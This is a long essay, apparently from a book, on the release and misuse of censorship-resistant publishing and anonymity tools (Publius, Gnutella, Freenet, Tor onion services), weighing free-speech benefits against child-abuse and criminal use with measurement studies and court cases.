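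Anderson designed his service so that not even the author could delete a file, because then neither a misused court order nor an armed threat to the author's family could force a deletion. This also meant that someone who posted a false accusation in anger, or published a list of informants without realising what it was, could not withdraw it. A release on an ordinary website can also become irreversible if other people copy the material, but Anderson's service was intended to make it so.

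Anderson expected the political argument that followed. He thought governments would complain that child pornographers and spies would use the service, and libertarians would answer that such people also use telephones. Software companies would ask for a way to let a judge destroy pirated copies. He thought a worldwide ban was unlikely, because law lags technology by a decade or so and governments rarely agree. The judge in his example is "ignorant or corrupt", but the design would block a careful judge with good reasons just as effectively.

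### How Publius works

Anderson left the detailed algorithms to others. Marc Waldman, a doctoral student at New York University, and Aviel Rubin and Lorrie Cranor of AT&T Labs built Publius, a system with similar aims that worked with ordinary web browsers. They took the name from the pseudonym under which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers.

Suppose Alice wants to publish a report. Her software encrypts it with a random key, then splits the key into *n* pieces, called shares, so that any *k* of them restore the key and fewer reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir invented this method, which uses the fact that three points determine a parabola, just as two determine a line. If *k* is 3, the software picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key, and each share is one point on the curve.

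With toy numbers, let the key be 7 and the curve *y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². The first three shares are the values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 23 and 40. Anyone who has all three can recover the key, in this case by working out 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Someone with only two shares is no closer to it, because for every possible key there is a parabola through those two points. (Real systems do the same with huge numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock.)

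Next, the software chooses a server for each share. It joins the report and the share and runs them through a hash function, which turns any file into a short number that changes completely if a single letter changes. It divides this number by the number of servers on a list that all users have, and uses the remainder to pick a server from the list. That server receives the share and a complete copy of the encrypted report. Publius splits only the key, although newspapers compared it to a jigsaw puzzle with pieces of the file scattered about.

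Alice gets a long web address made by joining the hashes. A reader, Bob, enters it in a browser connected to the Publius software. The software uses the hashes to locate the servers, fetches the encrypted report from one of them and shares from three, rebuilds the key and decrypts the report. It then recalculates the hashes. If anyone has altered the report, the new hashes won't match the address, and the software tries other servers.

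In the first release, the defaults were *n* = 10 shares and *k* = 3 needed to read the report, though the publisher could change both. With these defaults, a censor must remove *n* − *k* + 1 = 8 shares to make the report unreadable, because any three are enough to read it. This is harder if the shares are held by operators in several countries who don't want to help the censor.

Choosing a small *k* involved a trade-off, because it made updates easier to forge. Waldman and his colleagues, unlike Anderson, let publishers correct or delete their own work with a password. After an update, each server gave readers the address of the new version, and Bob's software followed it if *k* servers agreed. With a low *k*, a few dishonest operators could agree on a false address and send Bob to a forgery. Publishers could prevent this by switching updates off. They could also mark a file "Do Not Delete",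 which made the password useless to anyone who tried to beat it out of them, though server operators could still erase their own copies.

Publius did not hide Alice's connection to the servers, so someone watching the network, or an operator who kept a log, could find her computer's address. Waldman and colleagues advised publishers to add a separate tool such as Crowds, an earlier system of Rubin's that passes each request among randomly chosen users. They also discussed onion routing, which Tor later relied on. Server operators could also decrypt some files, because an update left the file's full address on each server, as Waldman (2003) pointed out in *Secure and Robust Censorship-Resistant Publishing Systems*.

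### AT&T's decision

John Schwartz broke the news in the *Washington Post* on 30 June 2000. AT&T's researchers were largely free to choose their own topics, but *Online and Unidentifiable?* (Schwartz, 2000) reported that corporate officers had written internal memos raising the possibility that people would use Publius to distribute child abuse images and other undesirable material. The company let the project continue anyway. Its spokesman, Michael Dickman, called it "only a research project at this point in time" and said that a two-month trial was meant partly to show whether people would abuse it.

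The same day, *Publius Censorship Resistant Publishing System* (Rubin, 2000) asked for volunteers to run servers from 28 July to 28 September. The team planned to make the network permanent if the trial went well. This looks like an early form of the staged release that OpenAI later used for its language model GPT-2, except that the researchers held back very little. They had already put a full description of the method online, and they gave away the source code, which was about 1,500 lines long. AT&T could have ended the trial if it went badly, but not stopped someone else from starting another network with the same code.

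The first release limited files to 100 kilobytes and had no search function, so a reader needed a file's exact address. The team would publish a directory of files it found interesting, and Rubin told CNET News.com that it would leave out music, pornography and anything else it considered uninteresting. "We don't view this as censorship," he said (Borland, 2000, *AT&T vows no censorship on new network*). His view is fair, since leaving a file out of a directory does not remove it from the servers. For the same reason, the directory could only make abuse less visible, and anyone could post the address of an unlisted file on another website.

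The team explained the size limit in two ways. In the paper, it is a "simple measure" against flooding, in which an attacker publishes junk until every disk is full. The Publius Project's *Publius Server FAQ* also mentions it in answer to a volunteer worried about disk space. In press coverage, the limit was a safeguard against misuse. Borland described it as one of several safeguards the designers built in and noted that 100 kilobytes was far too small for a song or a video. The *Industry Standard* also presented it as a precaution against abuse and quoted Rubin as saying "we tried to make it harder" (Shreve (2000), in *Avi Rubin*).

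Both reasons for the limit may well have been sincere. It was good at keeping out music, since 100 kilobytes held about six seconds of a typical MP3. It could not keep out the material that worried AT&T's officers, because a small photograph fit easily, and stolen medical records, libel and bomb-making instructions took up even less room. The limit therefore protected the record industry more than it protected victims of abuse or blackmail. Because it was a setting in free software, people who started their own network could raise it.

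Rubin's strongest assurance was that server administrators could band together to delete content they found abhorrent, which he told the *Post* he believed would include child abuse images. If a file's key were split across ten servers and any three shares could recover it, eight administrators would have to agree. They would also need to know the file's address, because each of them sees only scrambled data. If they could do this for an image of abuse, they could do it under legal pressure for one of Scientology's scriptures. Publius made such a removal slow and public enough that a single lawyer's letter would not achieve it. That is an advantage over Helsingius's position, but it depends on administrators agreeing about what is abhorrent and not agreeing to remove anything else.

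### The critics

Bruce Taylor, an anti-pornography activist at the National Law Center for Children and Families, told the *Post* that it was nice to be anonymous, "but who wants to be more anonymous than criminals". He said possible abuse did not mean the AT&T researchers shouldn't go ahead, though it did raise questions.

Rubin replied that people had always feared new technologies, and that they had once feared cars would help criminals escape. Zimmermann had used the same comparison for PGP. The comparison shows that a useful technology can have bad uses, but not that a particular technology is useful on balance. Cars also have number plates, and Publius was built to avoid that sort of traceability. A server that cannot read a file cannot be used to distinguish a dissident's photograph from a criminal's, so Rubin was more convincing when he said that it is very difficult to provide freedom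 of speech "and only have it work for things you want to hear".

He also had personal reasons for building the system. His grandparents had told him how people in Russia and Poland had beaten them for being Jewish, and he thought that if people had known more about the Holocaust while it was happening, somebody might have acted sooner. He described the ideal user as "a person in China observing abuses, on a day-to-day basis". He hoped that an organisation such as Amnesty International would recommend Publius.

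Scientific American's *Speech without Accountability* (2000) argued against the idea that Publius would help people living under censorship. Bennett Haselton of the Censorware Project, a group that opposed internet filtering, said that Publius protected only people who published, while China mainly censored by filtering what came into the country. He added that Chinese censors could easily detect someone fetching a Publius document. The magazine concluded that the system seemed to work only for people who already had the right to speak anonymously and read what they liked, and that it gave them a way to ignore limits set by politicians and judges.

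Haselton was right about readers in China. Publius also did not conceal the connection a witness would use to upload a report. Waldman later distinguished the same two kinds of censorship, blocking readers and removing documents, and said his work addressed only the second. But the magazine's conclusion went too far. Scientology's critics lived mostly in countries with free speech, which had not protected them from an opponent who could afford more lawyers. They could have used Publius, and so could an exile publishing abroad about events at home.

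### What the trial showed

The trial began in early August 2000, slightly later than planned. 100 people volunteered a server. Waldman sent them a small test program, and of the 53 who managed to install it, 39 went on to run the full software. Six more joined over the following weeks. By December there were servers in the United States, England, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland. One belonged to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a lobbying group in Washington.

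Readers and publishers also needed a proxy, the program that encrypts and decrypts documents. They could run their own or use a volunteer's, but the volunteer could then see everything they did and alter what they read. Of 33 people who offered to run a proxy for others, only eight did so at first. The rest mostly worried about slow connections or opening their machines to attack.

The designers had left logging out of the software to protect its users, so at the end they had to ask the original 39 server operators how many files each was storing. Twenty-seven replied, reporting an average of 60 files and a maximum of 92. Several operators had forgotten that the software was running. If the other servers were similar and most publishers kept the default of ten copies, the whole network held perhaps 250 different documents. Borland had reported that AT&T hoped for about 10,000 files.

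Four operators had kept their own logs, which recorded far more reading than publishing. Waldman thought this was probably because the project's website linked to sample documents for people to try. Few publishers wanted the permanence that *Scientific American* had found so striking, since an average of four files per server were marked "Do Not Delete."

AT&T ran the trial it had promised, partly to measure abuse, but these figures don't measure it. The system's privacy protections let operators count files but not read them. The operators reported no scandal, but they could not have distinguished illegal images from any other files. A better test might have relied on outsiders to report addresses that led to abusive material, or on an agreed sample of public links, and would have needed many more users.

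Almost all the operators were willing to continue, and some new ones joined after the two months, but the permanent network never launched and the project faded out in 2001. Waldman moved on to a design called Tangler, in which each stored block of data could belong to several documents. This made censorship harder, because an operator who deleted one document's blocks would damage others, but it would also have weakened the safeguard that Rubin had offered the *Post*.

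### AOL withdraws Gnutella

AOL had made a different decision about another program a few months earlier. Justin Frankel and Tom Pepper worked at Nullsoft, a small software firm that AOL had bought in June 1999 for shares then worth about $80 million. They were interested in Napster, which let people copy music from one another's computers. Napster kept a central index of everyone's files, and universities had begun to block it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Taming the Web* (2001), the two men spent two weeks writing a replacement they thought nobody could block.

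They put an unfinished version of Gnutella online on 14 March 2000. Demand was so high that Pepper had to close the website almost at once. Within hours AOL cancelled what it called an "unauthorized freelance project", but thousands of people already had the program. Programmers who had never worked for AOL studied how it behaved, wrote compatible versions and posted them on dozens of sites. Salesforce's managers forbade the release of Meatpistol, its red team's attack tool, while the code was still inside the company, whereas AOL acted after Gnutella's release and could only distance itself from a program it no longer influenced.

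Gnutella had no central index, so there was no company in the middle to sue. Each user's computer connected to a few others, called its neighbours, each of which connected to a few more. To find a song, it sent a request to its neighbours, which searched their own shared files and passed the request on to their neighbours, and so on across thousands of machines. A typical request was only 70 bytes long, but a computer might receive ten a second from each neighbour, or 5.6 kilobits per second. Ten neighbours sending at that rate would fill the 56-kilobit modem that most people used, leaving no capacity for downloads.

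Changes that made Gnutella less decentralized also made it much more usable. BearShare, a Gnutella program that Vincent Falco released in December 2000, sent most of the traffic through the faster machines. Others set up large servers that recorded which files nearby computers held, and lists of machines that new users could join through. LimeWire, which made another Gnutella program, reported that the number of users on the network grew tenfold between January and May 2001, while a consulting firm found that traffic on Napster, then in legal trouble, fell by 87%.

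But these machines were also identifiable, and MIT Technology Review predicted that copyright owners would trace them and put pressure on the companies that connected them to the internet. The people who had turned Gnutella into popular products were even easier to find. In October 2010 a federal judge in New York ordered LimeWire to disable its software's file-sharing functions. The order could not recall old copies or change programs that other people had written, but most users lost the company they relied on for new versions. This suggests that courts can still act against an irreversibly released technology when ordinary users depend on a business to maintain it.

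### Clarke releases Freenet

Clarke finished Freenet's design at the University of Edinburgh in 1999 and published working software in March 2000, the same month Gnutella appeared. Freenet's code was free, as Publius's was, but Freenet had no curated directory and gave nobody the power to remove a file by agreement.

Freenet's founders argued that people cannot speak freely unless they can speak anonymously, because someone may punish them afterwards. They also argued that any system for removing bad material needs someone to decide what is bad, and that groups disagree about which material is intolerable and which is necessary. Governments censor different things, but all of them have someone who makes that decision, so the founders concluded that no one should have that role in Freenet. They accepted that people would misuse it but believed the good uses would outweigh the bad.

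This argument is strong against a ministry of information, and the Scientology cases show that it also applies to courts in democracies. It is weakest for images of child abuse, because circulating such an image harms the child again, despite the founders' view that information is not itself the crime. Countries also broadly agree that these images should be illegal, so the problem of whose values to apply is much smaller. The remaining argument against removal is practical. Software cannot tell whether a removal falls within that agreement, so anyone who could seize the removal mechanism or compel its use could remove other material too.

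Each Freenet user sets aside some disk space, which the network fills with encrypted pieces of other people's files. In versions since 2008, every computer has a position between 0 and 1, and every piece of a file has a position in the same range, calculated from its hash. Suppose Bob's computer is looking for a piece at 0.42 and has neighbours at 0.10, 0.38 and 0.77. It sends the request to the one at 0.38. If that computer does not have the piece, it forwards the request to whichever of its own neighbours is closest to 0.42, and the search continues until the piece is found or the request has passed through the maximum number of computers. If the piece is found, it travels back along the same path, and the computers on the way can keep a copy.

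Freenet users who receive a request can't tell whether the neighbour who sent it wants the file or is only passing the request on. A censor who looks for a file creates more copies of it. Publishers can switch off their computers after uploading because other users hold the pieces, but they cannot delete them.

A file can still disappear, because a computer whose allotted space is full drops pieces that nobody has requested for a while. A document's survival therefore depends on its popularity. A widely traded illegal video may last for years, while a careful report on conditions in one provincial prison may vanish because too few people asked for it. Anderson's customers would have paid for fifty years of storage so that this could not happen.

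### Who used it

Early evidence on Freenet's users is thin and mostly second-hand. In 2001 MIT Technology Review reported that Freenet had a small number of users, most of them "pornography fans" and a few, according to Clarke, Chinese dissidents. That year a group called Freenet China began promoting the software to Chinese users. After the authorities blocked its website, the group distributed copies by email and on disks, and it reportedly had several thousand dedicated users in 2002.

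Freenet partly answers Haselton's objection to Publius. A reader who had the Freenet program on a disk did not need to visit a foreign website, and could find copies on computers inside the country. But censors could learn to recognise Freenet's traffic too, and later reportedly blocked its ordinary connections. In 2008 the developers added a darknet mode, in which a computer connects only to the computers of people its owner already knows. This mode is much harder to detect, but much less convenient for someone who knows no one else on the network.

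Most of the later public record comes from police investigations of child abuse images. In 2011 an officer on a Missouri task force thought he had found a way to identify people downloading them on Freenet. Every Freenet request carries a counter that limits how far it can travel. If each computer lowered the counter by one, a request that arrived with the counter at its maximum would have to come directly from the person who made it. Freenet's developers had anticipated this, and since 2008 a computer had only a 50% chance of lowering a counter that was at its maximum, so a neighbour who sent such a request might be passing on somebody else's.

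Brian Levine, a computer scientist who develops tools for police, and his colleagues published a statistical method in 2017. Freenet's maintainer objected that it was still based on a misunderstanding of the counter and on over-optimistic assumptions. Police in several American states used such evidence to obtain search warrants. In a 2020 case, the federal appeals court that covers Missouri let prosecutors use what officers had found because the officers had relied on their warrant in good faith. A Canadian judge found that a Peel Regional Police officer had exaggerated the power of such a method and left out important caveats when applying for a warrant, but did not consider that alone a reason to exclude the evidence.

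These cases show that people have used Freenet to obtain images of child abuse, and that its anonymity has not always protected them. The share of users who do this cannot be estimated from the cases, because police in the United States and Canada look for this crime and bring it to court, while a Chinese reader who uses Freenet successfully leaves no record. Police methods also put innocent users at risk, because their computers pass on requests that they did not make and cannot read.

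The original Freenet still runs under the name Hyphanet, which it took in 2023 when Clarke gave the old name to a new project. Its developers released the latest version on 13 September 2026.

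## Tor and its onion services

Publius could keep a document online, but it did not hide the connection the author used to upload it. Tor is a network that hides who is connecting to whom. It grew out of onion routing, which Paul Syverson and two colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory began developing in 1995. In 2004 Syverson presented Tor with Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, two developers from outside the navy, and they gave away the source code. A non-profit, the Tor Project, now maintains the software, partly with US government money, as Collier notes in *The Secret History of Tor*.

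Tor is two products, and each needs its own release decision. Tor Browser lets people visit ordinary websites without revealing where they are. Onion services, originally called hidden services, are sites that people can reach only through Tor and that hide their location from visitors. The 2004 paper presented onion services and the relay network that the browser now uses. Before the browser came out in 2008, people had to set up their existing programs to connect through Tor. The main argument for releasing Tor to everyone applies much more strongly to visiting ordinary websites than to onion services.

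### Three relays

Suppose Alice uses Tor to read a foreign newspaper. Her software downloads a list of relays, which are computers that volunteers run, and picks three: a guard, a middle relay and an exit. It sets up a separate key with each and encrypts her request in three layers. The guard removes the outer layer, which reveals only the middle relay's address. The middle relay removes the next layer, which reveals the exit's address, and the exit removes the last layer and contacts the newspaper. As a result, only the guard has Alice's address and only the exit has the newspaper's.

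Tor sends traffic through several relays so that no single operator can see who is visiting what. A single relay would be faster, and companies already sold such services, but its operator could see this information and a court could demand it, as one did from Johan Helsingius when he ran his remailer. Tor also deletes encryption keys after use, so an attacker who records a user's traffic and later takes over a relay still cannot decrypt it.

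A website sees the address of the Tor exit relay instead of the user's, so the relay's operator may receive complaints about what the user does. In *Tor*, Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson (2004) aimed to avoid burdening volunteer operators with heavy legal liability. Each operator can choose which destinations and types of traffic to allow. This offers some protection, though more to the volunteers than to anyone a user might harm.

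Tor's designers stated from the start that it is vulnerable to someone who can watch both ends of a connection and match the timing of what goes in with the timing of what comes out. If an attacker ran a tenth of the relays, and Alice's software was equally likely to choose any relay, the attacker would control both the guard and the exit in about one connection in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). Other systems make this matching harder by delaying messages, but few people would accept a half-hour delay when loading a web page.

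### Why the navy needed strangers

Encryption can hide what a naval officer reads on a foreign website, but the website's operator can still see where the visit comes from. If the navy had built Tor and kept it to itself, every connection leaving the network would have come from the navy. *Anonymity Loves Company* (Dingledine and Mathewson, 2005) argues that no organisation can build such a network only for its own use, because the network would make its members easier to identify. *Online Anonymity with Tor* (2009), a set of Tor Project slides, gives "Looks like a cop" as the conclusion an observer would draw about a visitor from a police-only network.

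A connection's anonymity set is everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, might have made it. Suppose a network's only users are 50 officers. A website's operator then knows that any visitor from the network is an officer, and has a 1 in 50 chance of guessing which one. If 950 civilians join and are just as likely to visit, the chance that a visitor is an officer falls to 5%, and the chance of guessing the right person falls to 1 in 1,000. With two million users, the officers would make up 0.0025% of the total. They gain this protection even if they never communicate with the newcomers.

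The sums assume that everyone in the crowd is equally likely to be the person the observer is looking for. Dingledine and Mathewson point out that if an observer is 98% sure the person is Alice and gives Bob and Carol 1% each, being in a group of three protects her very little. A crowd of students would do little to hide an officer who logs in to a naval server that no student would visit. So Tor needs many kinds of users as well as a large number of them.

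This made ease of use part of the security. A slow network that resists powerful attackers may attract so few people that it protects them less than a faster, weaker network with many users. Dingledine and Mathewson admitted that even the developers could not say which was safer, since they could not predict how many people would use each network or who would attack it. They also worried about careless beginners. If Bob's computer reveals that he is about to visit Alice's website, an observer can rule him out as the anonymous visitor to another site, leaving the other users fewer people to hide among.

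A passage that Lee quotes in *Fact-checking Pando's smears against Tor* recommends that an organisation that distrusts strangers' relays run its own within the shared network. The navy could therefore control part of the network, but it could not keep the public out without losing the benefit of sharing it.

The argument for publishing Tor openly is unusual because Tor needed many different users to provide anonymity. PGP would have encrypted letters just as well if Zimmermann had given it to only ten dissidents. Restricted access would have ruined Tor, because a version for approved human rights groups would have marked each user as a member of one. A staged release would also have weakened anonymity, since the earliest users would have had the smallest crowd to hide in. This happened to some extent anyway. In 2004 the network had 32 relays, and its users were mostly privacy enthusiasts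 with technical experience.

The argument that a larger crowd better protects each Tor user does not depend on welcoming criminals, whom the developers cannot exclude without learning who everyone is. But it gives little support to onion services. In 2017 Dingledine put the share of Tor users who connected to them at 3% (The Register, *Dark web doesn't exist, says Tor's Dingledine*, 2017). If all of those people had left a network of two million, 1.94 million would have remained, with no noticeable change in their protection. Onion services rely heavily on the crowd of Tor Browser users but add little to it, so they have to be justified by what they do.

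### How a visitor and a hidden site meet

Suppose Bob runs a political forum from a computer in his flat. If he used an ordinary web address, anyone could look up his computer's address and find out which company connects it to the internet. With an onion service, his software chooses several relays as introduction points, which will pass messages to him, and connects to each through a chain of other relays. It then publishes a signed entry, listing the introduction points, to a directory spread over thousands of relays. *The Tor Dark Net* (Owen and Savage, 2015) describes a version in which six relays held a copy of each entry and the six changed every day.

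Alice has Bob's onion address, perhaps from a friend. Her software works out which relays hold his entry and fetches it through three relays. It picks another relay as a rendezvous point and sends Bob's software a request to connect there, through one of his introduction points. Bob's software connects to the rendezvous point through its own chain of relays. The rendezvous point then passes encrypted messages between them. Neither learns where the other is, and whoever runs the rendezvous point doesn't learn where either of them is.

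An onion service hides a site but does not copy it, so Bob's forum, unlike a file on Freenet, exists on only one computer. If police find that computer and switch it off, the forum is gone unless he has a backup.

### The case against onion services

In *Tor Hidden Services Are a Failed Technology, Harming Children, Dissidents and Journalists*, Levine and Lynn (2020) argue that the Tor Project should stop work on onion services and look for another way to support free speech. Brian Levine is the computer scientist who had published a method for investigating Freenet users, and Lynn is his colleague at the University of Massachusetts. They do not object to Tor Browser, which they consider an important service.

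Critics' main charge is that onion services let people who abuse children organise. One site, Playpen, had more than 150,000 users. On the forums, abusers teach one another and come to see abuse as normal, and the archives continue to harm victims into adulthood. Counting images alone would miss this harm, because a forum can produce new abusers as well as new copies of images.

The Tor Project had answered an earlier version of this charge in December 2014. Dingledine said that onion services carried only 1.5% of Tor's traffic and that police also used and ran them, in a statement that Mathewson posted as *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*. In *Some thoughts on Hidden Services*, Mathewson made the same comparison with cars as Zimmermann and Rubin, and added that the only privacy tool nobody abuses is one too weak or too awkward for anyone to use. The 1.5% figure is good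 evidence against the view that Tor is mainly a network for criminals, but it does little to answer Levine and Lynn, because a very small share of a large network's traffic is enough to run a forum that does enormous damage.

Levine and Lynn also argue that onion services give dissidents a false sense of security. Governments with enough money can find a hidden site, as the FBI did with Playpen. Newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* invited sources to send documents through SecureDrop, which uses onion services, without clearly warning them that it might fail against such a government. The warnings were in academic papers that few sources could understand.

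This charge and the first can both be true, although a service that police can break into seems a poor refuge for criminals. Most police forces have small budgets for this work and thousands of suspects, whereas an intelligence agency may have a large budget and be looking for one dissident. The same protection could therefore be enough for many abusers but too little for the dissident.

Tor's developers published its main weakness in 2004 and have repaired others since. In 2024, German reporters revealed that investigators had identified a person who used an onion service. Isabela and Pavel (2024) replied for the Tor Project, in *Is Tor still safe to use?*, that the service had probably lacked a newer protection called Vanguards, though they could not confirm this and the exact method was still unclear. That is a reasonable answer about the software, but someone deciding whether to send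 a document needs to know roughly who could trace them. Levine and Lynn demanded, at a minimum, that the Tor Project state what resources an attacker would need. This is harder to object to than closure because honest users would lose nothing.

The last main argument against onion services is that they add almost nothing to Tor Browser. A dissident can use the browser to run a website on a server in a freer country, and a source can use it to reach a newspaper's ordinary site. On this view, hiding the location of the *New York Times* onion service is also pointless, because everyone knows who runs it.

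When a reader of the 2014 post asked why the Tor Project did not scrap onion services, Dingledine replied, "We do think about that option periodically." He wanted to give them a fair chance because they were at an early stage, and he listed uses that the browser could not easily replace. In some chat programs every user is an onion service, so there is no central computer from which someone could track them all. An activist's blog run as an onion service can also be harder to knock offline with a flood of traffic.

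Levine and Lynn's point holds for many publishers but not for some other users. A dissident who rents a foreign server must pay a company that can close the account or comply with a court order. Scientology's critics were in this position in the 1990s. Chat between two people at home involves no publisher. An onion address works only through Tor, so a source cannot open SecureDrop in an ordinary browser by mistake. Whether these benefits outweigh the abuse depends partly on how much of each there is, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways.

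### Sites, lookups and users

Published figures for misuse range from a few per cent to over 80%, mostly because researchers count different things. Suppose 1,000 people use Tor on a day when 800 onion sites are online, 16 of which hold images of child abuse. 950 people visit only ordinary websites, 40 each open one lawful onion site, and 10 each open all 16 abuse sites. Tor looks up a site's directory entry the first time each person opens it, so the directory receives 40 lookups for lawful sites and 160 for abuse sites, or 200 in total.

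| What a researcher could count | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Onion sites that hold abuse images | 16 of 800 | 2% |
| Lookups that are for abuse sites | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Onion service users who open abuse sites | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Tor users who open any onion site | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Tor users who open abuse sites | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |

These numbers are invented, but the first two shares are close to what Owen and Savage found, and the fourth is close to later estimates.

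For *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet*, Moore and Rid (2016) used software that followed links from one onion site to the next and sorted the pages by subject. It found 5,205 live sites, of which 2,723 had enough content to classify, and 1,547 of those, or 57%, were illicit. Drugs were the largest category. The 57% figure leaves out the nearly half of live sites that had too little content to classify, and it counts every site equally regardless of traffic, though it is often quoted as the criminal share of the "dark web".

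Following links also misses many onion sites. Owen and Savage found that 59% of the onion sites they examined linked only to themselves. The sites that a link-following program finds tend to be those whose owners want visitors. In *Evaluating Onion Address Collection Methods*, Höller and Mayrhofer (2025) give the example of a drug market that spreads its address as widely as it can, while a group of dissidents shares its address among a few people. Chat programs that run as onion services rarely appear in collections of onion addresses gathered this way.

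Estimates of the share of sites that hold abuse material differ by a factor of ten. A 2013 survey put it at 17.6% (206 of 1,171 onion services) and concluded that support for developing onion services should stop. Owen and Savage's figure was 2%, partly because they refused to download images and counted doubtful sites as ordinary pornography. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi et al., 2024) put it at about a fifth of the onion sites analysed. It also found that 11.1% of search sessions on Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites, were for such material. Searches are better evidence of demand than a count of sites, though people who already know where to go don't need to search.

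Owen and Savage ran 40 relays for six months to count lookups. Each relay held a small, changing part of the directory, so over time the researchers saw nearly all of it. They observed about 80,000 onion services, many of them short-lived, with an average of 45,000 active at a time. Towards the end, they downloaded the text of the sites that were still up and classified them by hand. Abuse sites received more than 80% of the lookups for the sites they could classify. The most popular one received about 168,000 a day, compared with about 8,000 for Silk Road, the best-known drug market.

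The Tor Project objected that most sites had disappeared before the classification, so the result might show only that abuse sites last longer than others. Mathewson also explained why lookups are a poor measure of visitors. Someone who spends hours on one chat site causes about one lookup, while someone who glances at 100 sites causes about 100. Unreliable sites also attract repeated lookups. In his example, 1,000 people use onion services to chat, 100 to buy Cuban cigars and 10 to read conspiracy theories. If those 10 spend hours a day on dozens of sites that keep going offline, the count will heavily over-represent them.

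Police could also have inflated the number. Fabio Pietrosanti, who helped to run a service that opened onion sites in ordinary browsers, suggested in a comment on the Tor Project's post that child protection agencies in some 25 countries were scanning the same few sites around the clock. Owen and Savage thought such agencies could account for only a small part of the total. Arithmetic supports them, at least for the busiest site, because each of 25 agencies would have had to look it up every 13 seconds to account for all its lookups. But no one knows how many of the lookups came from other automated programs.

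Levine and Lynn's claim that abuse sites account for 83% of onion service "traffic" seems to be based on this count. Owen and Savage did not measure traffic, and they warned against using their figures to estimate numbers of people. Their result is still serious evidence of intense interest in abuse sites.

For *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (2020), Jardine, Lindner and Owenson ran about 1% of Tor's entry relays from December 2018 to August 2019 and recorded what share of users in each country connected to onion services. The average was 6.7%, with 7.8% in countries that the research group Freedom House rates as free and 4.8% in those it rates as not free. The paper treats onion-service users as the ones likely to be doing harm. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner pointed out that a larger share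 of users in repressive countries use Tor to reach the ordinary web.

The 6.7% is a rough proxy for harm because it includes people who read the BBC's onion site and leaves out anyone who uses Tor to attack an ordinary website. Such attackers may matter a good deal. In *The Trouble with Tor*, the internet company Cloudflare called 94% of the requests its customers received through Tor malicious, mostly automated attempts to harm them. One program can make as many requests as thousands of readers, so the 94% is not a share of users. Jardine and colleagues also could not see users who enter Tor through unlisted relays, as many people in censored countries must.

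Since 2021 researchers have had to change their methods, because Tor's directory relays no longer see the addresses of the sites they list, only a scrambled key that changes regularly. This makes misuse harder to measure, and Levine and Lynn saw such changes as the Tor Project refusing even to track it. But the old design let a stranger with 40 relays collect addresses that their owners had never published, including those of private chats, so the change also protected innocent users.

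Höller and Mayrhofer partly got around this. They gathered 482,614 published addresses from code repositories, search engines and other lists, worked out the scrambled keys that each would have used during 2024, and compared these with the records of 50 relays they ran. Only about 30% of some 704 million lookups found an entry, and the collected addresses accounted for two thirds of those. About 13% of successful lookups were for computers that run Bitcoin and similar currencies, and 12% were for sites with a public security certificate, whose owners rarely have a reason to hide. They tentatively concluded that almost a quarter of onion service use is not illegal.

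The other three quarters are not necessarily illegal, since a third of the successful lookups went to addresses the researchers could not identify. The lawful quarter includes Bitcoin computers contacting one another automatically, which is not the kind of use Tor's defenders have in mind. Moving all those computers off Tor would not silence any dissidents. The study shows how easily the choice of sample changes the answer, since most earlier researchers had left the Bitcoin computers out.

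### Evidence of benefit

Tor had about two million daily users in 2015 and slightly fewer in 2020, and most of them visited ordinary websites. The number of onion services, however, has grown from Owen and Savage's figure of 45,000 to an estimated 170,000, reported by The Next Web (2021), and about 800,000 in 2025. This number is a poor measure of how many people use onion services, because many sites are copies of others and most have hardly any visitors.

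The clearest evidence that Tor helps people under censorship is the effort governments put into blocking it. China blocked every relay on the public list. The Tor Project responded with unlisted entry relays, called bridges, which it gives out a few at a time so that a censor cannot easily collect them all. When China searched outgoing connections for signs of Tor, the developers disguised Tor connections as ordinary web traffic. China then began testing suspicious computers abroad to see whether they responded like Tor relays. Russia ordered Tor blocked in December 2021. During the protests in Iran in September 2022, there was a sharp rise in the use of Snowflake, which disguises a Tor connection as something like a video call. Almost all of this is evidence for the value of the browser rather than onion services, since people can usually read a banned foreign newspaper without an onion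 service.

Several large organisations have run onion versions of their sites, including Facebook, the BBC, ProPublica and the CIA. In April 2016 Facebook reported that more than a million people had used Facebook over Tor in a month, including people who used its normal address. Höller and Mayrhofer found 3,848 onion addresses advertised by ordinary websites. Together, these addresses accounted for nearly 4% of successful lookups.

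In March 2025 Alec Muffett, an engineer who had worked on Facebook's onion site, reported in *The New York Times shutting down its Tor Onion Service* that the newspaper was closing its own. He thought the Tor Project had focused on narrow technical work at the expense of getting more people to use onion services. The closure fits Levine and Lynn's view that a famous publisher gains little from an onion site, since readers can still open the newspaper's normal website with Tor Browser.

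SecureDrop is a better test of the technology, because its users may have a lot to lose. Owen and Savage found it prominent among the whistleblowing sites, which received only a tiny share of lookups. Newspapers have good reason not to reveal which stories began with a SecureDrop message, so nobody can list SecureDrop's successes. Lookups are a bad measure here as well, because a source who sends one set of documents exposing a crime might cause a single lookup, fewer than a visitor to a drug market causes in an afternoon.

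### Police successes and the demand for action in 2025

Police have repeatedly closed onion services and arrested the people behind them. In October 2013 the FBI arrested the founder of Silk Road. Dingledine wrote that day that there was no evidence so far that anyone had compromised Tor itself, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Can we still trust Tor*. The article blamed the founder's downfall on "shockingly dumb missteps". By 2020 the Playpen investigation had led to 898 arrests, and police had rescued 296 children from abuse.

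Those arrests are a large achievement, and they show that police can investigate crimes committed through Tor. But they amount to about 0.6% of Playpen's 150,000 users. Some people may have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably inactive, but most members seem to have escaped arrest. Investigators can shut down a forum and arrest its leaders without catching the other members, who can then join another forum.

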